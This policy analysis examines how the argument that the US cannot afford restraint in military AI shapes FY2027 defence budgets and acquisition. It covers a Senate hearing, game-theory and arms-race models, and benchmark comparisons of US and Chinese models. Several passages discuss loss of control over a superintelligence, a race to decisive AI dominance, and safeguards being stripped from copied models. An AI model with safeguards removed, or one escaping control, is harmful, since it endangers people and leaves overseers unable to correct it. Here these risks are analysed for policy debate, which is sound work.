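# Arms-race reasoning in military AI budgets and defence acquisition

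## Military AI, restraint and how defence money is decided

The restraint argument is that a state should not hold back on military artificial intelligence (AI), because doing so gives its rivals an advantage. US officials, legislators and companies make this argument often, usually with China as the rival. They make it in speeches and also in budget and procurement debates, where a committee that accepts it may add billions to a programme or remove a requirement to test a weapon further before soldiers use it.

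For fiscal year 2027, the US budget year that began on 1 October 2026, President Donald Trump asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for defence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, counted $58.5 billion in the request for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It counted another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

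### What military AI covers

"Military AI" is a loose label, most easily sorted by use. In analysis and targeting support, software such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System sifts images, signals and reports and points people towards things to examine or strike. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets without a further human decision. Ukraine's army moved in that direction in 2024 with attack drones meant to keep working despite Russian jamming, though their autonomy varies by design. In cyber operations, a program might look for flaws in an opponent's software, or in one's own so that engineers can fix them first. The last group is planning and office work. The Senate Armed Services Committee, for instance, wants the whole Defense Department to have AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for "enterprise use".

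Budget documents mix these uses. One $6.8 billion item in Greenberg Traurig's list pays for putting AI into "military and business activities". A finding that China is ahead in drone swarms would be a reason to spend on swarms or on defences against them, but not on better software for processing invoices. Yet both purchases can be classed as AI and defended with the same argument.

### Four kinds of restraint

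Restraint also takes several forms. A state can decide not to build a weapon, to build it more slowly, to test it longer before use, or to limit how its forces may use it. The strength of the restraint argument differs for each.

Arms-race reasoning is strongest when a state is considering not building a weapon at all. If a rival's new weapon could decide a battle and catching up would take years, a state that abstained may discover its mistake too late to correct it. Even then, the right response need not be the same weapon. A navy facing drone swarms may get more from a cheap way of shooting them down than from a swarm of its own.

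A country loses something by building more slowly only if it could have built faster. In July 2025 Congress gave the Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) a large one-time sum. Almost a year later the department had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and the committee considered this slow compared with ordinary annual funding. That figure should be read with care, because the department has until 2029 to commit the money, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. But where a programme cannot use money any faster, a smaller appropriation this year gives a rival very little advantage.

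Longer testing delays a weapon's use but gives the state a better chance that it works. A weapon that fails in combat gives no advantage, so anyone who wants to cut the tests has to show that those tests would have found little wrong. Limits on use differ because the weapon already exists. A government can often lift a limit by order in a crisis, and a rival gains only if the limit still applies when fighting starts. However, an order may not remove a limit's effects in time, because troops train within the limits they have, and a restriction in a supplier's contract or in the software may take longer to remove than the order takes to write.

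The first two kinds of restraint mostly concern money and the other two mostly concern rules, so a legislator can accept that rivals are dangerous and still vote for restraint. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 defence bill opens with an "axis of aggressors" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same bill would add more than $1 billion for unmanned vessels. It would also write into law the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, now department policy under Directive 3000.09, along with testing requirements and a set of prohibited uses.

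### How the Pentagon prepares its request

Funding for any of this starts inside the department, in a yearly process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). The *Defense Primer* (2024) on PPBE, from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sets out who does what. The process typically begins more than two years before the budget year, which for 2027 means 2024, under the previous president.

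In the planning phase, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy leads the drafting of the Defense Planning Guidance, an internal document that tells the armed services where to invest and what to give up. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, contributes, as do the services and the commanders who run operations around the world. The guidance follows the administration's "views on potential threats", among other things. A claim about a rival can first enter the process at this stage, where outsiders have little chance to check it. The claim may have more influence here than at any later stage, because it shapes what the services propose before Congress sees any figures.

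In the next stage, programming, each service and defence agency writes a five-year spending plan and describes the risks of underfunding programmes. This is a second opportunity to make claims about what a rival will have by then. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) reviews the plans. The Comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, then checks the budget for the first year and sends it to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The president usually submits the result to Congress in February, but the 2027 request arrived on 3 April 2026.

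### Authorization and appropriation

Congress sets defence policy and funding in two steps. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and authorises programmes. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bills that provide the money. The NDAA provides no money itself, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA calls it a fairly reliable sign of what Congress will later fund.

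Both Armed Services Committees begin with posture hearings, at which the Secretary of Defense (Pete Hegseth, for the 2027 request) and the heads of the services defend the request in person. These hearings are the most public point at which a claim about China can enter the budget process. A less public one is the draft legislation that the department sends to Congress for inclusion in the NDAA. The department can use these drafts to ask for changes to rules as well as for money, and it sent its fourth package for 2027 on 11 May.

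Members then amend and vote on the bill in a session called a markup. The House committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee followed on 10 June by 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee met behind closed doors, as it generally does, so outsiders could not hear which claims about rivals influenced the votes. But they can read the report that each committee files with its bill, where the committee gives its reasons and instructs the department.

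The legislation then fell behind schedule. On 14 July Democrats blocked the Senate bill from reaching the floor, over the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget. The House passed its bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212. On 8 December, more than two months into the fiscal year, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week reported in *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) that the two did not yet agree.

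Appropriations came later still. The House committee approved its defence bill by 34 to 27 on 24 June, as Ripon Advance reported in *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate committee's explanatory statement did not come until November. It cites the same four countries as the Armed Services Committee does to justify about $1.07 trillion, which is within roughly $25 million of the president's request for the same bill. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee instead called for a "realistic" strategy that would not need a yearly request of this size. A claim about rivals can therefore get a programme considered, but the amount of funding also depends on many other factors.

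When the yearly spending bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds the government at the previous year's level. According to CSIS, 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 began under a stopgap or a government shutdown. The stopgap for fiscal 2027 ran to 11 December, and on 8 December the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed to extend it to 19 March 2027. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon may not start new programmes, which include much of military AI, or raise production rates unless Congress grants an exception.

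The department's argument against this delay resembles the argument against restraint, although nobody chooses the delay as a form of restraint. In its *DoD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* of January 2025, it complained that adversaries do not face "the statutory restrictions we do", nor the disruption of long periods of stopgap funding. This extends the argument from deliberate caution to any procedure that takes time. The claim concerns only procedure, and the absence of continuing resolutions in China does not show that its armed forces field weapons sooner.

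### Money outside the yearly bills

Two further routes bypass the regular bills. One is reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a minority trying to block them. Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution, a plan that sets the amounts. For 2027 the administration requested about $1.15 trillion through the yearly bills and $350 billion through reconciliation.

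Most of the new money for military AI was in the second part. It included $46 billion of the $58.5 billion for AI and networks, as well as the $54.6 billion requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon's office for autonomous systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that, by September, the Department of Defense was weighing its options in case Congress did not approve the full $1.5 trillion.

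About 70 per cent of the $350 billion would go to accounts that the Office of the Secretary of Defense manages for the whole department. CSIS warns that the public budget documents give limited information on what these accounts would pay for, which allows the office great flexibility and reduces congressional oversight. When legislators have fewer details of a programme to judge, the case for funding it depends more on claims about a rival.

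*How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (Forecast International, 2026) shows that none of the committee bills released by August included the $350 billion. The budget resolutions then before the two chambers allowed $60 billion for defence. When Trump pressed for the full sum again on 12 November, it was still unclear whether enough Republicans would support it (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Senate appropriators objected more to the method than to the purpose. They moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into their yearly bill, arguing that manufacturers need steady funding before they will expand (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

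The other route is an emergency supplemental, an extra request for costs the annual budget did not foresee. In June 2026 the White House asked for $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for DoD, mainly because of the war with Iran. Almost $12 billion of it was for drones, satellite networks, advanced computing and other priorities, and CSIS judged that parts of the request had no evident direct connection to the war. An emergency bill can therefore include items whose real justification is a longer competition with another country.

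### From requirement to support

Acquisition is the path from a military need to a weapon in service. It begins with a requirement, in which a service describes something it must be able to do but cannot yet do. Officials call this shortfall a capability gap and often measure it against a rival's forces, so claims about the rival can also enter here. Companies or government laboratories then develop a design, usually through prototypes. Testing follows, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office separate from the programmes it examines, judges whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. If the service goes ahead, it buys the weapon in quantity and supports it for years with repairs, training and, for AI, new software. In 2024 the department ran requirements and programme management through two formal systems that worked alongside PPBE. Congress has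 since ordered broad reforms in the NDAA for 2026. Development and testing draw on the research budget, purchases on the procurement budget, and much of the support on operation and maintenance, so the department must persuade Congress to fund a weapon several times, often years apart.

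## The argument step by step, and when its conclusion follows

Whenever the department asks for money or a looser rule, the restraint argument justifies the request only if five claims are true:

1. The rival is building the capability.
2. The rival would not hold back if this country did.
3. The capability gives a real military advantage.
4. Restraint would slow this country by an amount that matters.
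5. The proposed money or rule change would close the gap.

Purchases, trained units and large exercises are good evidence that a rival is building a capability. A research paper or a prototype at an arms fair is weaker evidence, because armed forces look into many things they never buy. The claim fails if the rival's programme has stalled, or if the rival is building something else.

Satellite photographs can't show what a rival would do if this country held back. The closest evidence is how the rival acted when others cancelled, delayed or limited a weapon, and its own reasons for building. A state that wants underwater drones to watch its own coast will probably want them whatever the United States does. But if a rival has slowed down when others did, or has accepted limits that outsiders could check, there is good reason to doubt that it would build regardless.

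Combat use can confirm a military advantage, and so can realistic trials against an opponent who is free to adapt. Adaptation matters because it can end an advantage quickly. A drone that overwhelms defences in its first month may be defeated by a cheap jammer in its third, and an advantage that brief does not justify ten years of spending.

To show that restraint causes a delay, an official needs two schedules, one with the restraint and one without. If a programme is waiting for chips, trained crews or contracting staff, dropping a test saves no time. For a rule that a human must approve each strike, the official would compare how long approval takes with how long the weapon has to act, both in seconds.

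The last claim is the most specific. Confirming it requires establishing what the money would buy, by what date, and whether the rival leads in that same area. Appropriating money does not immediately produce a capability, as the Pentagon's slowness in committing its 2025 funds suggests.

If all five claims hold, restraint puts a state at a military disadvantage. Whether the state should accept that disadvantage depends on what it gets in return, which might be a weapon that works, fewer accidents or a rival with less reason to build. The conclusion that the state should not hold back follows only if the disadvantage outweighs these benefits, and none of the five claims establishes that it does. A weapon may still be worth buying if one of the claims fails. A navy might want mine-hunting drones even if no rival had any, but it would then have to argue for them on other grounds.

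### The hearing of 19 May 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) is the transcript of a budget hearing before its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The main witness was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked him almost exactly the question that people arguing for restraint have to answer.

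Slotkin favours competing with China. In her opening statement she compared AI to the nuclear race and put China about 6 to 12 months behind. She has also introduced a bill on guardrails for military AI. She said it would require a human to take part in life-and-death decisions, prohibit launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, and ban domestic surveillance.

She first asked why it was important to win. Michael answered that Chinese developers were using distillation to copy American models for a fraction of the price, then removing the safeguards so that the copies could serve as cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He said that the Communist Party could direct the country's AI industry to build whatever it wanted, and that China was willing to use AI for intelligence in ways the United States had not yet contemplated.

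This covers in outline two of the five claims, that China is building and that the result would be dangerous, but only for AI in general and not for any weapon in the budget. Michael's remark about the Party concerns what China can do and leaves open whether it would accept a limit if the United States did.

Slotkin then turned to her main question, how the United States could keep its values "but still win this race" when, in her view, it needs guardrails and China has none. Michael replied that the country had to stay ahead on chips, power, innovation and capital. He said that doing so had produced the 6-to-12-month lead, which the country could perhaps extend. He also discussed the theft of models and security inside AI companies, and ended by saying that there was no one solution.

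Michael did not mention human control, nuclear launch or surveillance, and he did not claim that restraint would slow the United States down. Unless it would, guardrails do not conflict with winning. If the lead depends on chips, power, capital and secrecy, requiring a person to decide on nuclear launch would not reduce it. Michael may well think that some guardrails would slow the country down, and he was answering at the end of a five-minute round, but he gave Slotkin no reason to withdraw her bill.

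His best evidence on that point came later, when Joni Ernst, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, asked whether Directive 3000.09 was keeping pace with DAWG, whose budget would rise from $225 million to about $55 billion. Michael said that the directive needed updating, partly because of what adversaries could now do. One of his examples was an interceptor in space that would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. If human approval took 30 seconds, it would use up a third of that time. The example supports an exception for missile defence, where the target is a missile, but it has no bearing on surveillance or on who decides to launch a nuclear weapon. Michael himself said that policy should treat different autonomous systems according to their risk.

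In her second round of questions, Slotkin addressed how a rival responds. She said that Americans had not trusted the Soviet Union before they began arms control talks with it, and that she would not accept "no rules" on the grounds that China would behave badly. She then asked why the administration was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Michael said the theory was that if China could buy American chips two versions behind the latest, its developers would come to rely on them and it would have less reason to build its own chip industry.

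This is a prediction about how China would react to an American choice, and the claim that China would not hold back requires one too. When Slotkin asked for evidence, Michael said that China could not reverse engineer such chips, and that the total for export was smaller than the 250,000 chips in the largest American data centre. Both points suggest that the sale would do limited harm, but neither is evidence that China would slow its own chip-making. The two positions are also in some tension, because the chip policy depends on Chinese technology programmes responding to what Washington does, while the restraint argument depends on Chinese military AI not responding. Both could be true, but someone would have to show why the two cases differ.

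Michael said the $55 billion autonomous warfare request would pay for drones, counter-drone systems and other things needed for the next war. He did not say which Chinese capability it would match.

### Two games

Two simple games show how much depends on the rival's response. In both, two states choose at the same time whether to build a weapon or hold back. The numbers give the value of each outcome to one state, and the game is symmetric, so the other state faces the same choices and values.

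| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| This state builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| This state restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if its rival holds back, a state gets 4 points by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better by one point either way, so the state doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

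The assurance game differs only in its top two payoffs, so a state would rather that nobody had the weapon than have it alone. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but anyone who doubts that the others will stay goes for the rabbit.

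Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. The expected payoff from restraint is then 4p, and the expected payoff from building is 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The two are equal when p is one half, and restraint has the higher expected payoff when p is above that.

In the assurance game, the familiar claim that China will build it anyway therefore means that p is below one half, which evidence could disprove. In the prisoner's dilemma, the case for building doesn't depend on this claim, because building is the better choice even if China is certain not to build. An official whose main reason for building is that China cannot be trusted is treating the situation as an assurance game, perhaps without meaning to, and should be interested in anything that would raise p.

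The right game depends on the weapon. Two governments might both prefer a world in which no computer can launch a nuclear missile. But a government that could be the only one with better software for sorting satellite images seems less likely to give it up.

Planners sometimes leave out the most important outcome, in which neither side builds. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covers the cases where only Britain builds a railway, only Russia does, or both do. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but it would avoid the much worse position of facing a Russian railway without one of its own. The memorandum favours building but never mentions that both countries might build nothing, an omission that Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis. A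 budget justification that compares only "we build" with "they build and we do not" has the same fault.

### What verification changes

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping to a limit, through satellites, inspections or other means. It changes what each state expects the other to do. It doesn't change the payoffs, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on racing to build superintelligent AI. In the assurance game, changing expectations can be enough to change a state's best choice. Even imperfect inspections make building the worse choice instead of the better one if they raise p from 0.4 to 0.6.

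In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, verification achieves nothing, since a state that knows its rival is holding back still does better by building. Verification begins to help when the two states face the same choice every year. Suppose each will build permanently once it catches the other cheating. A state that keeps to the limit gets 3 a year. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until the other side notices, and 1 a year from then on. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year's result relative to this year's, and let n be the number of years before the other side notices. Keeping to the limit is the better choice if wⁿ is at least one third. When detection takes one year, a government will comply if w is a little over one third. When it takes five years, w has to be above 0.8, which is difficult for politicians who face elections.

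Detection is likely to be slow for much of military AI. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight. Inspecting the software carries a security risk, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the inspector how to defeat the weapon. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off between transparency and security from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider it the main reason arms control is rare.

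### The security dilemma

So far each state has known what the other's choice meant. In practice a state sees new weapons and has to guess what they are for. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which a state tries to become safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, the same navy could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet before the First World War, the British regarded it as an offensive weapon aimed at them, often overlooking that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

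Jervis argues that two conditions make the security dilemma milder: defending is easier than attacking, and defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Military AI often does not meet the second condition. Software that finds targets faster would help a state both to stop an invasion and to carry one out. A short-range system for shooting down drones is less threatening to a neighbour.

Jervis thinks the strongest force behind the dilemma is the fear of being the only one to show restraint, and the assurance game gives an idea of how strong it is. If restraint while the rival builds is worth 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the state could catch up quickly, restraint becomes the better choice once p reaches one third instead of one half. States that can survive being cheated can wait instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. The American debate over the hydrogen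 bomb centred on whether the United States could safely fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that it would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain".

A country with a lead in AI, and with the industry to recover from a surprise, may be able to be patient, depending on what kind of strength it has. Jervis warns that if a state becomes safe by being much more powerful than everyone else, it can use its safety as a base for exploiting others, and they will arm. Michael told the subcommittee that American troops would suffer in combat unless the country kept a "dominant technological advantage", but American dominance itself gives planners in Beijing a reason to arm.

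### Richardson's model

Games with a single choice leave out how two states go on reacting to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described that process with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how strongly cost and fatigue restrain the first and second country, respectively. The terms g and h, which Richardson called grievances, stand for any pressure to arm that does not depend on the rival's present forces.

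Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives these levels as x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The balance is stable if ab is greater than kl, that is, if the restraint from cost outweighs the two countries' reactions to each other.

In this example, k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and h = 10, and the first country changes only its own grievance term, g.

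| g | First country (x) | Rival (y) | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | −6.7 |

Suppose both countries start at 20 and the first drops its grievance to zero. Its arms fall to 6.7, and the rival's fall to 13.3, although nothing in the rival's own politics has changed. The first country now faces a third fewer weapons, and the two together have half as many as before. But they are no longer equal, because the rival has twice as many weapons as the first country. A supporter of restraint can cite the reductions and an opponent can cite the imbalance, and both will be right about the numbers. They disagree about whether safety depends on how many weapons the rival has or on who has more.

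The timing helps the opponent's case. If the terms are yearly rates, the first country's arms start falling immediately, at 10 a year, while the rival's stay level at first because it has nothing to react to yet. After one year the gap is 5.2, more than three quarters of its final size, but the rival has made only a fifth of its eventual cut. A committee that reviews the policy at the next budget will therefore see most of the disadvantage and little of the benefit.

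A build-up also has mixed effects. If g doubles to 20, the first country gains a lead of 6.7, but the rival's arms rise from 20 to 26.7.

In this model, the claim that a rival would not hold back means that l is zero. The rival then stays at 10 whatever the first country does, so restraint does not lead it to reduce. But the same assumption rules out a popular reason for building, that a show of strength will persuade the rival to give up. A rival that ignores restraint because it is following its own plans may ignore a build-up for the same reason.

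If kl is greater than ab, the two sides' reactions outweigh the drag and there is no stable level of arms. An arms race can then begin even when both grievance terms are negative, meaning that neither country has any aggressive purpose. Richardson concluded that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. Jervis makes a similar point about the British and German fleets.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith quotes Richardson as saying the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Smith adds that two countries' arms can grow together for purely domestic reasons, and that there is limited statistical support for stable equations of this type. With AI, it is also unclear what x and y would measure. Spending is the obvious candidate,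 but one country may get far more from the same sum than another.

### Racing and safety

Restraint can also mean taking more care over a system that a state intends to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

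With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities, because the stronger team can see how close its rival is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. Two random draws between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so average safety is one third. More competitors also raise the risk, which reaches 80 per cent with five teams that know no capabilities. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the risk for two teams to zero when they know neither capability and to 42 per cent when they know both.

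Both camps can also use this model. People who want the United States to extend its lead can argue that a leader with a larger margin will be more careful, as the stronger team is in the model. People who want talks with China can cite the fall in risk when enmity falls. The finding that information raises risk is a weaker objection to arms control than it sounds, because the information in question is how capable rivals are. Teams in the model cannot inspect each other's safety precautions or make their own depend on them, so it does not test whether verified restraint would help.

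The score c − s assumes that restraint slows a state down, with each unit of caution reducing its speed by exactly one unit. In weapons programmes the loss of speed is often smaller, because a test that finds a fault early can save a year of repairs later. Ordinary weapons also differ in who suffers. Being first to field a drone seldom decides a war, and a poorly tested drone mainly endangers the side using it and nearby civilians. A military that expects to suffer the effects of its own mistakes has some reason to be careful even in a race.

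### The race to superintelligence

The restraint argument is most extreme when applied to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance over states without it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to reach human-level AI first.

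Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind such a race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for the state that starts it. A rival that expects decisive defeat has reason to attack the project before it is finished, or to steal its results. If no attack comes, the winner must still control a system that is by assumption stronger than the armed forces of great powers. Such an advantage would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it. If control succeeds, the few people who hold it have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could undermine the democracy the race was meant to defend.

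They conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it shows restraint alone. Restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival also shows restraint exceeds one in nine.

That figure is low because the payoff for building alone is set at only 2. A government that expected to control its superintelligence, and did not expect an attack, might value building alone above 10, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could decide to build despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.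 It should stop once verification brings the chance of China building below 10 per cent.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion. The three risks are losing the race, setting off a war and losing control of the AI. They also report an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, even with a superintelligence's help. If he is right, superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, so rivals would have less reason to attack, but the case for racing would also be gone. Rendall and colleagues add that states might become quick to use force in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike were mistaken.

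The danger of preventive war is more open to doubt. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over a computing project that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues grant this, but think the danger would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. The objection also creates a problem for supporters of a race, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence are not racing towards it.

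Aschenbrenner responds to the problem of control by arguing that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. The stronger team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves this way. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so. The second assumption seems the weakest point in the case for racing, since a lead improves safety only if the country that holds it is willing to give some of it up.

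The two papers differ somewhat on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which are visible by satellite. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman concede in a note that such progress would make control harder. An agreement might therefore work for some years and then fail.

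Rendall and colleagues also question whether the rival is building superintelligence at all. China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing toward it, but they warn that China may feel compelled to start if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

### How much carries over to ordinary military AI

Most military AI does not pose these dangers. A better targeting program or a larger drone swarm gives an edge that a rival can copy or counter, so the rival has no reason to risk a war to prevent it. Losing control of a swarm could kill many people, but it would not endanger the state that built it. Without such dangers, states have much less reason for mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma is probably the better description for many systems. This does not contradict Katzke and Futerman, who distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of keeping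 a general technological lead over China, and say that keeping the lead does not require that race.

Verification also gets harder. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman think arms control for it is unlikely to succeed. They suggest separate agreements for narrower uses of AI, such as autonomous drones or automated cyberattacks.

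The part of the argument about nuclear weapons does carry over. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and increase the temptation to hand launch decisions to machines, above all for a weaker state that is losing ground. A mistaken launch would be a disaster for both countries, whichever had the better software. Slotkin's rule on nuclear launch is therefore much closer to the assurance game than anything in the $55 billion request for autonomous systems.

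## How a rival's progress is estimated, and how estimates have fared

Claims that a rival is building a capability, or that restraint would give it the lead, depend on an estimate of the rival's progress. Neither Slotkin nor Michael gave a source for their range of 6 to 12 months in the transcript of the May 2026 hearing that the Senate Armed Services Committee published. Slotkin mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race with China, which may be the source. Michael said the American lead had grown by a few months in the latest evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

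### Comparing AI models

Michael was probably thinking of an evaluation that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released on 1 May, eighteen days before the hearing. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. That fits Slotkin's range, but CAISI did not report that the lead had grown. Michael may have been comparing the result with an older one, or thinking of another evaluation.

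CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that any model can attempt. Seven of them are a fair basis for comparing DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
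| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems in science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert science questions | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

The Chinese model was nearly level in mathematics and science. Most of the gap came from hacking, rewriting software and abstract puzzles. CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

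CAISI combined these scores into a single number using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of five subject areas equal weight. On its final scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI then found that GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier, was at about DeepSeek's level.

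A military buyer could reasonably choose not to weight the rows equally. A cyber command would care mostly about the hacking row and see a wide gap, while a laboratory that wants help with physics would see hardly any.

The choice of tests matters even more. By DeepSeek's published results, its model was about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI put the lag at eight months, partly because it included tests that DeepSeek had not reported and some that are not public. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, which guards well against picking tests that favour a particular answer. But CAISI has a stake in the result. Its duties include assessing foreign AI, and it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

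Other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their owners' computers. Across 17 benchmarks, the open-weight models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, probably because developers can tune a model towards questions they have already seen. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so people often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States.

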